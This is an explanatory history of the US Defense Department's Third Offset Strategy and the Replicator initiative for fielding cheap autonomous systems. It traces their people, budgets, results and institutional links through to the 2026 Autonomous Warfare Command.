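# The Replicator Initiative and the Third Offset Strategy

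## What the Third Offset Strategy proposed

The Third Offset Strategy was a US Defense Department effort from 2014 to 2017 to restore American superiority over China and Russia in conventional (non-nuclear) war, chiefly through artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy. In August 2023, the department began Replicator, a two-year push to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems to counter China's advantage in numbers. Autonomous systems are machines that carry out part of their task without continuous human control. Robert Work, a retired Marine artillery officer who served as deputy secretary of defense from May 2014 to July 2017, led the Third Offset and supplied many of its ideas.

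### The first two offsets

An offset strategy is a plan to cancel an opponent's military advantage, usually numbers, with a different advantage, usually technology. Work (2015) said in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* that the United States does not try to match a great power "tank for tank, person for person, ship for ship, missile for missile." He thought technology was not enough without new kinds of units and new ways of fighting that use it, and that armed forces also have to show an opponent enough of the result to make an attack look hopeless.

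In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground forces as the United States and its key allies in Western Europe. According to the RAND Corporation study *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), President Eisenhower thought that tripling the American force there would cripple the economy. His administration relied instead on nuclear weapons, including small ones for the battlefield. That threat became less credible as the Soviet arsenal grew. By the 1970s the two nuclear arsenals were roughly equal, and a war that began with battlefield nuclear weapons could have escalated to an all-out nuclear exchange.

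The second offset began with a 1973 Pentagon study, the Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program, which sought a solution to this problem. The study proposed conventional weapons accurate enough to be used in place of nuclear ones. Stealth aircraft, better sensors and digital computing followed, and in 1982 the Army published AirLand Battle, a doctrine for striking the successive waves of a Soviet attack in depth. American forces used these technologies and this doctrine against Iraq in 1991, though never against the Soviet Union. They won within six weeks, but later research also attributes the victory to the weakness of the Iraqi army and the coalition's leadership and logistics.

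Nobody in the Eisenhower administration spoke of a First Offset; the numbering came later. Work took the idea from a video, posted in January 2014, in which Paul Kaminski, a leading figure in the development of stealth, described how the United States had twice used technology to offset Soviet strengths. Stephanie O'Sullivan, then the second-ranking US intelligence official, later called the story a "myth" that helped people in the Pentagon think more freely. Gentile and colleagues point out that because the Warsaw Pact never invaded, nobody can show that either offset would have stopped it. William Perry, who helped design the second offset, made a fairly modest claim for the approach, placing offsets within a Cold War "holding strategy" that left the geopolitical conditions unchanged (quoted in Manea, 2018, *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence*).

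### The problem Work posed

For about 25 years after the Cold War, the United States had a near monopoly on guided weapons and on battle networks, which link the sensors, command posts and weapons used to find a target, decide on it and strike it. Work argued that this monopoly was ending. China and Russia were spending heavily to reach rough parity in guided weapons, and would be able to fire long-range missile salvos as dense and accurate as America's. Pentagon leaders believed that the two countries had also caught up in battle networks and were already working to disrupt the American one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* (2017).

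Geography made this worse. In the transcript of the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, from November 2015, Work describes opponents who have as many guided weapons as the United States and a "homefield advantage." American forces would have to cross an ocean, break into the region under missile fire, and then fight an enemy with equally advanced weapons, all amid cyber and electronic attacks. Pentagon planners call this the anti-access/area-denial problem. Work saw an early example of such fighting in eastern Ukraine, where Ukrainian commanders reported that Russian-directed artillery hit them within minutes of their using the radio.

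Gentile and colleagues record how far defense planners thought China and Russia had caught up, but do not judge whether the planners were right. In 2014 it was still a minority view in Washington that either country was a "competitor", and Work complained that the Obama White House would not accept language describing China as a potential adversary. The Third Offset was therefore partly an argument about whom the United States should prepare to fight.

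Work's stated goal was to avoid that fight by strengthening conventional deterrence. He specifically wanted deterrence by denial, which means convincing an opponent that an attack would fail even if it went well at first. The budget left little room to do this by adding forces. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *DepSecDef Work Details 2017 Budget* (2016), he described the task as making "a force that is essentially flat become more effective."

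Work proposed to do so with better networks. If both sides have many accurate missiles, the side that understands the battle sooner and decides faster can get more out of the same number. Work also thought that Chinese and Russian planners had moved from destroying individual ships and aircraft to "battling the network," so the network needed protecting as well as improving. The Defense Science Board, an expert panel that advises the Pentagon, had concluded that improving it meant exploiting AI and autonomy, according to Work's account in European-Security's *Deputy Secretary Discusses Third Offset, First Organizational Construct*. In remarks that Brookings reported, he called putting both into the battle network "the most important thing we can do first."

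### Five building blocks

Work called the approach human-machine teaming. The term covered both machines that help people make decisions and crewed forces that fight alongside uncrewed ones. In his December 2015 speech, he divided the approach into five components and gave examples of each, many from equipment that already existed.

Learning machines would handle tasks that move too fast for a person. Work pointed to Iron Dome, the Israeli air defense system, which calculates where each incoming missile will land and does not fire at those headed for open ground. Cyber defense was another such task. In electronic warfare, an American crew that encountered an unfamiliar signal had to report it after landing and wait for engineers to devise a response. Two programs at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, aimed to find the response during the flight. Work also expected learning machines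 to sift intelligence for early signs of operations like Russia's use of unmarked troops in Ukraine. He said that only humans should decide when to use lethal force.

The second component, human-machine collaboration, meant using computers to help people make better decisions faster. The example was the helmet of the F-35 fighter. The aircraft gathers information from all directions, processes it and displays the result in front of the pilot's eyes. Work told the Reagan forum that the F-35 was really a flying sensor computer, and that critics who complained about its speed and turning had missed the point.

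Assisted human operations covered gear that helps a person carry out a task, such as wearable electronics, heads-up displays for infantry and perhaps exoskeletons. Work compared this gear to a car that beeps when the driver drifts out of a lane. He distinguished assisted operations from "enhanced" human operations, which he said rivals were pursuing and which clearly alarmed him.

Human-machine combat teaming used crewed and uncrewed vehicles in the same operation. The Army had designed its Apache helicopter and Gray Eagle drone to work together, and the Navy had done the same with its P-8 patrol aircraft and Triton drone. Work wanted to go much further, and described small boats operating in swarms and large underwater vehicles releasing smaller ones that then form networks. Until then an uncrewed system had needed several operators, but he wanted a single mission commander to direct a whole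 swarm.

The last component was a class of network-enabled weapons that could keep working under electronic and cyber attack. Engineers were modifying the Small Diameter Bomb, for instance, to find its target without GPS. Work described these weapons as "semi-autonomous" and moments later listed them as "autonomous" but defined neither word.

All five were to run on what Work called a learning network. He gave the example of a commander who fires seven missiles at a group of warships. One flies high and observes how the ships defend themselves. It detects something new and reports back, a learning machine proposes a countermeasure, and the commander approves a change to the software of the next seven missiles, which then do better. Work admitted that many people in his own department doubted that anyone could perfect such a network or protect it. He replied that good design and learning defenses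 made it possible, and that the United States needed it in any case, although needing the network does not make it more feasible.

### The chess analogy

Work used a story about chess to explain why people should stay in the loop. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Work thought a less famous event mattered more: in 2005, two amateurs with three personal computers won a $20,000 tournament against grandmasters and powerful machines. Chess players call a human and computer playing together a "centaur." Freedberg (2015) explained in *Centaur Army* that the software advises and the human chooses the move. This appealed to the military because the pair might outplay either partner alone, and a person would keep the final decision.

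If the human half makes the difference, the side with better people wins even when both sides have the same computers, so applying the analogy to the United States assumes that American personnel are better. Freedberg described people as the one American advantage that China cannot copy or steal. Work argued that young people who had grown up with technology in a democracy would beat those who had grown up with it under an authoritarian government. His "hypothesis" was that authoritarian rulers distrust their people and so drift toward full automation. As evidence, he cited Soviet plans for a fully automated strike system and a prediction of fully robotic units by Valery Gerasimov, Russia's chief of general staff. If such governments copied the American approach instead, they would have to give junior officers more initiative, which Work thought might make their armed forces, and in time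 their societies, less dangerous.

One Soviet program and one general's forecast do not establish how authoritarian armies behave. Work also counted both imitation and refusal to imitate as good for the United States, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against him. When asked whether the advantage in people would last, he was more careful than Freedberg and said only that the country had a marked one at the start. The chess story also fits only part of his program. A centaur needs time to think, but Work wanted learning machines specifically for missile defense and cyber defense, where people have no time to think.

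### From announcement to budget

Work had the outline ready within weeks of taking office, but his superior, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel, launched the strategy publicly. On November 15, 2014, Hagel signed a memo creating the Defense Innovation Initiative and gave a speech about it at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he expected the initiative to grow into a "game-changing third 'offset' strategy," and its effect on the budget to grow with it. Hagel did not commit to any particular technology. He argued that the important part of the earlier offsets was their combination of new systems with new operational concepts.

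The choice of AI and autonomy came out of the studies that followed. Hagel's initiative revived the 1973 Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program under the same name, and Stephen Welby, the Pentagon's research chief, ran it. His team looked at least 20 years ahead and asked how to fight a great power that has as many guided weapons as the United States and would be fighting closer to home. Meanwhile, the Defense Science Board studied autonomy. Its members told Work that they believed AI had reached an inflection point but could not prove it. When Work's staff compared the long-range program with two nearer-term efforts, he estimated that the three agreed "about 70 to 75 percent of the time." He took that as grounds for confidence, though agreement among Pentagon planners is weaker evidence than a test of their answer would have been.

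Inside the Pentagon, Work pushed the agenda through a quarterly panel of senior officials and a working group under it known as the Breakfast Club. Ylli Bajraktari, one of his aides, recalled that about a third of the Breakfast Club believed in the project at first, another third came because they had orders to, and the rest were curious skeptics. The armed services resisted most. They feared losing brigades, squadrons and ships to pay for new technology, while Work thought they cared too much about the size of their forces.

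The first public cost figures for the effort came with the fiscal 2017 budget, published in February 2016. A senior official told Defense News (2016) that the Pentagon was asking for $3.6 billion for fiscal 2017 and $18 billion over five years. Defense News also obtained a list of the main uses of the money.

| Use | Five-year request ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Countering anti-access/area-denial systems | 3.0 |
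| Submarine and undersea warfare | 3.0 |
| Human-machine collaboration and teaming | 3.0 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 1.7 |
| Guided munitions | 0.5 |
| Wargames, concept tests and demonstrations | 0.5 |
| Remainder | 6.3 |
| Total | 18.0 |

The remainder was for classified work, which Inside Defense put at more than $6 billion. The Third Offset came to about 0.6 percent of the $582.7 billion that Carter (2016), Hagel's successor as defense secretary, requested from Congress for one year. Only a sixth of the five-year sum was labeled for human-machine teaming, supposedly the strategy's central idea.

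Even these figures are uncertain. Mike McCord, the Pentagon's comptroller, told reporters that the budget system had no "tag" to identify programs as Third Offset ideas. Katherine Blakeley, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, arrived at about $1 billion by counting only the research areas that Work had named, Federal News Network reported. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, in an article that the Niskanen Center quoted, found a mixture of small new research programs, classified work and faster spending on existing projects. Work himself said that the F-35 and the Air Force's new bomber fitted the strategy, although both predated it, so the label could cover much that the Pentagon would have bought anyway.

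He told Breaking Defense that the department needed another year of thinking before it would make "any firm bets." The plan for 2017 was to run as many demonstrations as possible and let the next administration choose among them.

### No document, and soon no label

According to C4ISRNET, Welby told a Washington audience in September 2016 that "there is no third offset strategy document" in his desk or in Work's safe. He called the Third Offset an "ambitional idea," a way to focus thinking across the department. A month later, Carter (2016) said in *Secretary of Defense Speech* that officials were spreading money across many technologies because they were not yet certain what the offset would be or where it would come from. He added that it might not be an offset in the traditional sense.

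The Third Offset was not a finished strategy, but planners in the 1970s did not have one either, and Welby noted that people recognized the earlier offsets only in retrospect. Still, the second offset had started from a specific battlefield problem, and critics doubted that the third was as disciplined. Some of the analysts whose views the Congressional Research Service collected thought that it lacked priorities and offered the same fix for every defense problem. Others expected it to fail because of the Pentagon's slow purchasing system, whatever its merits, and a few saw it as an excuse for more spending.

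The effort also depended heavily on two people, Carter and Work, and the Trump administration took office in January 2017. That month C4ISRNET published a forecast that the Third Offset would meet with "benign neglect." Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, a senior defense intelligence officer, suggested dropping the name and leaving historians to decide whether it had been an offset. The forecast proved roughly right. The new defense secretary, James Mattis, had told the Senate that the areas of investment were generally worthwhile, but he did not use the term "Third Offset" in office. He told General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that it was a method for getting new capabilities and not a strategy. Work left in July 2017. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, a former Boeing executive, chaired the senior panel only once, and it last met in mid-2018.

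Gentile and colleagues at RAND argue that the Third Offset ended largely because it had succeeded. The 2018 National Defense Strategy named China as a strategic competitor, put competition between states ahead of terrorism, and listed AI and autonomy among the technologies that mattered most. Elbridge Colby, then a senior Pentagon strategy official, said the department could not have produced the strategy without the Third Offset, though he found the strategy broader and less focused on technology. The argument rests largely on interviews with people who had worked on the Third Offset, and Gentile and colleagues concede that nobody can demonstrate a direct link between it and the 2018 strategy. Russia's seizure of Crimea and China's military buildup were also pushing American opinion in the same direction.

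RAND's assessment is much less favorable on the original aim, finding that the Third Offset produced no set of capabilities that offset those of China or Russia during its short life. Selva worried that even the ideas might be dropped when another secretary wrote another strategy. Some of the offices lasted longer, including the Defense Innovation Unit, which Carter had set up to bring in commercial technology and which the Pentagon made permanent in August 2018.

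## What Replicator set out to do and what became of it

Kathleen Hicks, who held Work's old post of deputy secretary of defense from 2021 to January 2025, announced Replicator at an industry conference in Washington on August 28, 2023. She said that China's biggest advantage was mass, or military strength in numbers: "more ships, more missiles, more people." She said the United States would answer with "mass of our own." TWZ's *Replicator Is DoD's Big Play To Build Thousands Of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), published the same day, quotes her goal of fielding autonomous systems "at a scale of multiple thousands, in multiple domains" within 18 to 24 months. The deadline was therefore the end of August 2025.

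The systems had to be attritable, or cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them in combat. Hicks named no models or prices. She pointed to technology that had helped Ukraine, including the Switchblade, a small drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. She also wanted systems that could keep working when an enemy jams their communications. The Pentagon would keep its large, expensive ships and aircraft, but she thought it had been too slow to add platforms that are "small, smart, cheap, and many." Hicks promised to follow the department's existing approach to responsible AI, which TWZ took as a sign that people might still make decisions about lethal force.

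Nine days later she gave a second speech, summarized in the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023). She asked the audience to imagine solar-powered pods of sensors at sea, ground vehicles that scout ahead of troops, and satellites launched scores at a time. Explaining the name, she said "the 'replication' isn't just about production," because the Pentagon would also repeat the method to field whatever it needed next just as quickly.

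The second aim, reforming how the Pentagon buys technology, came first, according to *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), an insiders' history by Hicks and Aaron Sherman, who was her speechwriter. From 2021 her staff had studied how new technology reaches troops and found more than 40 barriers. The worst was a "valley of death" between a working prototype and large-scale production. In June 2023 an adviser, Joy Shanaberger, proposed pushing a single capability through the system as an example to everyone else. They called the plan a "Trojan Horse" and later "The Thing," and only then settled on uncrewed systems. The services had been slow to adopt these for decades, Indo-Pacific Command wanted them for a possible war with China, and the Chinese company DJI dominated the market for small drones.

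### How the Pentagon chose the systems

Hicks ran Replicator through a steering group, not through a new office or a new program with its own budget line. She signed the group's charter on the day of the launch. Under the charter, the group would focus on one operational gap at a time for 18 months. Each gap had to be an important problem for the joint force that existing efforts were not solving fast enough. It also had to need a solution in less than one five-year planning cycle, one that commercial technology might speed up.

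For the first round, Hicks had already chosen attritable autonomous systems. Pentagon staff worked with Indo-Pacific Command to decide which missions the systems should perform. The armed services then nominated systems that they were already developing, and the team compared them against a set of criteria to decide which to accelerate first. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) would also ask companies for new systems where the services had nothing suitable, probably starting with aerial drones, according to its *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023).

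The steering group met every quarter under Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. DIU's director, Doug Beck, chaired a monthly working group. Hicks called DIU the "engine room." Its staff looked for technical, legal and bureaucratic obstacles and brought together the people who could remove them. The services still bought the systems themselves.

Most of the time saved came from doing the checks in parallel. Normally a regional command, the Joint Staff and a military department each confirm in turn that a system meets a real need, and a memo can wait for weeks at each office. For Replicator, officials from all three settled the question on one secure call. Meanwhile, other teams worked out how many units a factory could build, what each would cost, and which existing contracts the services could use. Hicks and Sherman write that these steps can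 take one to two years. The steering group first met in late September 2023, and Hicks approved the first set of systems shortly before Christmas. This sped up only the approvals, and companies still had to build the systems.

Leaving the purchases to the services was partly a concession to Congress. In July 2023 the Senate's appropriators had objected to giving the Pentagon blanket authority to start programs outside the normal budget review. Hicks also had in mind the central task force that Robert Gates, defense secretary from 2006 to 2011, had used to get surveillance drones to Iraq and Afghanistan quickly. Hicks and Sherman think the task force did little to change how the services bought equipment afterward.

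Hicks told only a small circle about the plan before the launch, so that nobody could delay it or water it down. Some Pentagon officials complained, and many in industry and Congress were surprised. Her team did not disclose most models and quantities, so that China would not learn them. By December 2023, executives were complaining anonymously to Politico that the effort was confusing. Writing the secrecy rules took longer than planned because DIU had no authority to classify information. Hicks and Sherman say they should have foreseen that problem. They also concede that giving the total cost earlier might have prevented some of the criticism.

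### Finding the money

Hicks had promised not to ask for new money in fiscal 2024. Her team planned to find about $500 million in existing budgets for the first year and to put another $500 million in the fiscal 2025 request. She did not confirm the total of about $1 billion until March 2024.

The plan assumed that Congress would pass budgets roughly on time, but Congress passed the fiscal 2024 defense budget almost six months late. While they waited, Pentagon officials asked to move unspent money out of other accounts. Congress canceled the funding in those accounts and put the money into the 2024 defense bill for Replicator. The amount made public was "more than $200,000,000," which Hicks and Sherman say was below the real total.

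For fiscal 2025 Congress passed no regular defense budget and largely froze spending at the previous year's levels. In April 2025 Senator Roger Wicker, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said that Replicator had spent $500 million, half the planned sum. The other half seems to have come on July 4, 2025, eight weeks before the deadline, in a separate budget law that included $500 million for attritable autonomous systems. Late funding may explain some of the late deliveries, though no public record connects the two.

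### Two tranches and a second round

The Pentagon announced the first tranche, or batch, of systems in May 2024, five months after Hicks approved it, but named only one of the several systems in it. The first deliveries reached troops a few weeks later. The systems the Pentagon has acknowledged include the Switchblade 600, made by the drone manufacturer AeroVironment.

Hicks approved a second tranche that summer and announced it in November 2024. It focused more on software, including communications that resist jamming and programs that let different kinds of uncrewed systems work together. TWZ had predicted when Replicator launched that networking would probably be the hardest part. The second tranche also included cheap long-range strike weapons and small drones for infantry companies. Hicks funded the software but told the services and commands to find their own money for most of the rest,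 hoping they would treat the systems as their own.

In November 2024 the Pentagon also published contract figures for both tranches. It had considered more than 500 companies and made awards to over 30 hardware and software firms, three-quarters of which were not traditional defense contractors. More than 50 other companies had subcontracts. These figures show that Replicator reached new suppliers, but they do not include how many weapons those suppliers delivered.

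By then Replicator had a second round, Replicator 2, which aimed to protect important bases and concentrations of troops from small drones. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin signed the memo for it on September 27, 2024. Austin had commanded forces in Iraq, where cheap roadside bombs killed and wounded many Americans, and he saw drones as a similar threat. Unidentified drones had also flown over bases in the United States. Hicks kept the idea of the first round, which had come as a surprise, but this time she and Grady consulted the services and regional commands before offering Austin a choice of problems. She also called the head of each military department before Austin signed.

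### Did Replicator meet its target?

In August 2024 Hicks said that Replicator was on track to meet its goal by the end of August 2025, according to Air University's *Defense Community Increasing Pace of Innovation, Hicks Says*. She repeated this just before leaving office in January 2025. In June 2025 Pete Hegseth, Austin's successor, told the Senate that Replicator 1 had made "enormous strides" toward fielding multiple thousands of systems. Neither official said how many systems had been fielded.

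The closest thing to a public count of deliveries came from a former DIU official who left the Pentagon in June 2025. At a Brookings event that August, he said that by the time he left, troops had received "hundreds" of systems and "thousands more" were on contract. Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler (2025) identify the hundreds as Switchblades in *Is Replicator Replicable?*. If they are right, the public evidence for deliveries covers only one type of flying weapon, although Hicks had promised systems in several domains.

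The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that the program was behind schedule and that some of the chosen systems were unreliable, too expensive or unfinished. It also reported that the Pentagon had moved Replicator 1 from DIU to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new division of Special Operations Command, partly because of delays.

Hicks and Sherman reply that they have had no inside information since January 2025, so they cannot say whether industry delivered enough systems by the deadline or, if not, why. They mention one possible cause, the high winds and wildfires in Southern California that disrupted AeroVironment's production, and suggest that the Pentagon may have reached the target number since. They do not answer the complaints about reliability and cost. Elsewhere they cite the same Journal article as credible evidence that other Pentagon projects now use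 Replicator's approach.

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads Indo-Pacific Command, was more positive in December 2025. Asked what had become of Replicator, he quoted the film *Young Frankenstein*, "It's alive." He said that his forces were already using it in exercises, out of public view, and that the work had made "even greater strides" in recent months. Paparo is in a position to know, since Replicator 1 was mainly for his forces. His statement shows that the effort had survived, but he gave no numbers to show whether it had met its target.

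The evidence suggests that Replicator missed its deadline and may have reached its target later. With about two months left, deliveries numbered in the hundreds, and neither the Pentagon nor the initiative's founders have since said publicly that it was on time. Outsiders cannot confirm this while the quantities remain secret.

Replicator's other aim, to create a process the Pentagon could repeat, is harder to measure. Haley and colleagues, one of whom had worked at DIU, interviewed 29 people in government, industry and universities. The main obstacles they list include moving money between accounts, resistance from the services, and maintaining the new hardware and software. One thing that helped, they report, was the direct involvement of senior leaders, and Hicks and Sherman also count leadership from the top among their main lessons. This dependence on senior leaders makes the process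 fragile, since it works best when a deputy secretary has the time and will to follow one project closely. Hicks was able to start the process a second time with Replicator 2, but she was still in office, so this doesn't show whether it would work under a successor.

The target soon looked small. In November 2025 Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll said the Army wanted to buy at least a million drones within two to three years. Hicks and Sherman believe Replicator helped lay the foundation for such plans. It may have, but the war in Ukraine was also pushing the Army to buy drones in large numbers.

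### From task forces to a command

Hicks had avoided creating a new organization, but the Pentagon under Hegseth created several. On August 28, 2025, exactly two years after the launch speech, Hegseth set up Joint Interagency Task Force 401 to lead the department's work against drones and transferred Replicator 2's resources to it. In January 2026, the task force announced its first purchase under the Replicator 2 name, for defense against drones in the United States.

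DAWG inherited Replicator 1 as much more money was flowing into the field. Hicks and Sherman estimate from their reading of the July 2025 budget law that it put between $4 billion and $8 billion into expanding Replicator 1's capabilities. That is several times the original budget, though the wide range reflects how hard the spending is to trace. Michael Horowitz, who had advised on Replicator while at the Pentagon, and two colleagues counted at least $7.7 billion in the law for "precise mass," Horowitz's term for large numbers of cheap, accurate systems. Neither figure is DAWG's own budget.

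For fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion above the discretionary request for priorities that include drones and defenses against them, along with much costlier items such as shipbuilding and missile defense. The committee argues that progress depends on steady annual increases rather than "one-time infusions of cash," which is what the 2025 law provided.

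In July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). The job covers both offensive and defensive systems, which Replicator 1 and 2 had treated separately. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed going further, with a combatant command for robotic warfare under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

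Hegseth announced such a command on September 30, 2026, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems in all the services. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it will have "service-like authorities." Combatant commands normally fight with equipment that the services buy, but Hegseth wants this one to "fuse procurement with operations." He argued that Ukraine's advantage came from a system built to adapt, not from any one type of drone. The military departments are also creating career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare.

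A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Hegseth named it after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen helped defeat a larger French army. Its leaders are Owen West, who took leave as director of DIU, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes an open letter from October in which they said they would judge success by how quickly an operational problem gets a solution that troops can use at scale. Hicks had set much the same test for Replicator. The Army is forming its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command under an October 1 memo, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026).

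Vincent (2026) obtained a timetable that West and Strasiser issued on November 30 and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December and send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027. The command should begin initial operations by October 1, 2027. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange," the comparison between what an attacker spends on a weapon and what the defender spends or loses to it. A new combatant command and its unusual powers require legislation, which Congress has not yet passed. If Congress does not pass it, West and Strasiser wrote, Hegseth can delegate authorities the department already has.

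## What Replicator inherited from the Third Offset

Hicks and her aides say almost nothing about the Third Offset when they explain where Replicator came from. Yet public records show that several of them worked in the Pentagon during the Third Offset, and that two offices Ash Carter founded later helped with Replicator. The evidence that Replicator also took its ideas from the Third Offset is weaker, because the clearest claims come from men who used to work for Robert Work.

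### The people and their lessons

Aaron Sherman, who suggested the name Replicator and worked with Hicks on the launch speech, had written speeches for Hagel and Carter. Mike McCord was the Pentagon's comptroller during the Third Offset and again in 2023, when he joined the group preparing Replicator. Doug Beck, the DIU director, had worked with the unit in its earliest days under Carter, as Hicks said in her May 2023 *Keynote Address at the Ash Carter Exchange on Innovation and National Security*.

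By October 2016, Hicks was at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that held a conference on the Third Offset that month. In March 2017, she and her colleague Andrew Hunter advised the Trump administration in *What Will Replace the Third Offset?*, published in Defense One. They expected the administration to drop the name and did not mind, as long as it kept some framework for directing new technology. They offered four lessons from past efforts. Replicator's charter and public record allow a comparison with these lessons, though Hicks and Sherman do not make one.

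The advice that Replicator followed most closely was to describe the military problem clearly. Hicks and Hunter contrasted this with "transformation," a Pentagon slogan of the early 2000s. The 2001 defense review used the word 89 times, and officials told their staff to "sprinkle some transformation" on ideas that needed funding. Hicks and Hunter thought the Third Offset also began vaguely and only later narrowed to deterring opponents with advanced battle networks. Replicator focused on one gap at a time, although in the first round Hicks chose the type of equipment before her staff had settled its missions. Replicator 2 fits the advice better because it began with a threat.

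Hicks and Hunter also warned against letting one priority crowd out other military problems. They thought the Third Offset and Air-Sea Battle, an earlier concept for combining air and naval forces, had seemed to neglect ground forces and concentrate on China. Russia's actions in Ukraine and Syria then exposed the gap. Replicator 1 also concentrated on China. The plan to repeat the process with other problems partly addressed this concern, and the second problem arose largely in the Middle East and at bases in the United States.

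Replicator did less well on their next point, that technology is not enough. They wrote that recent initiatives had "a decidedly materiel bent," while new concepts, organizational design and large exercises had difficulty getting attention and money. That criticism applies to Replicator too, since its steering group concentrated on getting equipment and software to troops. Work on how to fight went on elsewhere, notably in a Joint Warfighting Concept that Austin approved in 2021 and in a series of joint experiments, though Replicator's staff did look for promising systems in those experiments.

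Finally, they urged the Pentagon to build on American strengths as well as repair weaknesses. They put alliances first among those strengths, but allies barely figure in Hicks and Sherman's account. They also mentioned the ability to reveal new weapons when America chose, and Hicks's partial secrecy about Replicator was consistent with that idea. Within days Chinese state television ran a program about Replicator that included a hologram of Hicks. Beijing had evidently noticed, though this does not show that it was deterred.

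The match is therefore uneven, and the advice is so general that even a close match would not prove influence. Hicks and Sherman cite the 2017 article once, in an endnote to a remark about labels changing during reforms. The words "Third Offset" appear in their history only in that article's title.

Hicks and Sherman write at much greater length about Robert Gates, who ordered thousands of mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq and Afghanistan although, by his own account, no senior official supported the plan. Casualties among troops in these vehicles were about 75 percent lower than in Humvees. Hicks and Sherman concluded from this, much as they did from his drone task force, that pressure from the top can produce equipment quickly without changing how the Pentagon normally buys it.

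### The drone that became a tanker

Hicks and Sherman do describe one experience that overlaps with the Third Offset years. The Navy had planned an uncrewed aircraft, the Unmanned Carrier-Launched Surveillance and Strike system (UCLASS), that would fly from carriers, gather intelligence and attack targets. In 2013, more than a year before Hagel announced the Third Offset, the Navy lowered the aircraft's requirements, reportedly under pressure from the Joint Staff. Hicks, whose job then included checking that the Pentagon's investments matched its strategy, was surprised to see strong supporters of uncrewed aircraft retreat from the bolder version.

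The second change came in March 2016, when the Third Offset was well under way. In budget testimony that Sherman wrote, Carter announced that UCLASS would become a refueling aircraft, later named the MQ-25 Stingray. Hicks and Sherman quote analysts who asked how a system designed for the anti-access problem had turned into "a non-stealthy tanker" and blamed resistance in the Navy. Hicks and Sherman are more cautious, and allow that the decisions may have been right for the program.

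A carrier-based strike drone lost its strike role while Carter and Work were promoting human-machine teaming. An uncrewed tanker can support crewed fighters, which is teaming of a kind, but it is very different from the swarms Work described. Hicks and Sherman write that such experiences convinced them that the Pentagon had to break its pattern with uncrewed systems. A public deadline and quarterly reviews by the deputy secretary were ways to do that. But Hicks left the services in charge of buying, so Replicator depended on the same organizations whose resistance had worried her.

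UCLASS is good evidence that Replicator's founders learned from the Third Offset years. But they took it as a warning, and its problems began before the Third Offset existed.

### The offices

DIU is the clearest institutional link. Carter founded it in 2015 as DIUx, and eight years later Hicks made it Replicator's coordinator. Replicator also relied on authority and money that DIU gained after the Third Offset years. In April 2023 Austin had DIU's director report directly to him, and Congress gave DIU $983 million for fiscal 2024.

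The Strategic Capabilities Office has an older and looser connection. Carter set it up while he was deputy secretary, before Work took that job. In her May 2023 speech, Hicks credited the office with turning the SM-6, an interceptor missile, into an anti-ship weapon. The office also developed Perdix, a 3D-printed micro-drone that flies in swarms, and in October 2016 it tested one of the world's largest micro-drone swarms. Sherman wrote the speeches in which Carter announced the program.

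Hicks and Sherman call the office an early pathfinder in attritable autonomous systems but describe its work on Replicator as more administrative. It contributed to the steering group and, in the spring of 2024, issued Replicator's delayed secrecy rules. Hicks and Sherman do not trace any Replicator system to Perdix.

Project Maven, which brought AI to troops in the field, also links Replicator to the Third Offset. Greg Grant, who directed Work's senior panel, told Manea (2025, *Interview with Greg Grant*) that Maven was probably the best example of an idea that the panel found and Work then backed. Grant said most of the Pentagon's AI work at the time consisted of "hobby projects." Hicks and Sherman name Maven among the efforts they built on after 2021 as they prepared the data and software that uncrewed systems would need.

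Hicks ran Replicator much as Work had run the Third Offset, through a quarterly panel with a working group under it. Grant recalls that Work's group met in the conference room next to his office, and that he would look in to ask what they had come up with against China. But Hicks and Sherman trace their steering group to one that Hicks created in 2021, not to Work's. The resemblance may mean little, because a deputy secretary has few other ways to get the services to cooperate.

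### The ideas

In January 2014, a few months before he became deputy secretary, Work and Shawn Brimley published *20YY*, which predicted that uncrewed and autonomous systems would take a central place in war. The five building blocks Work described the next year included crewed forces fighting alongside swarms. In *An extract from the chapter AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy*, Work adds machines that team with other machines. He and his colleagues expected such teams to lead to "algorithmic warfare," a gradual step in the development of battle networks that might still have revolutionary results. Replicator's second tranche paid for software that makes such teams possible. The software closely resembles Work's idea, but Hicks and Sherman do not credit it to him.

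Price is a better test of whether Replicator descended from the Third Offset, since Replicator's systems had to be cheap enough to lose. According to Grant, Work admired hypersonic missiles but thought them far too expensive to buy in large numbers. Work concluded that only low-cost systems could deliver "massed precision," and pressed for a new generation of cheaper autonomous systems. Grant says the department was slow to take this up. Work's idea is very close to Horowitz's "precise mass" and to Replicator.

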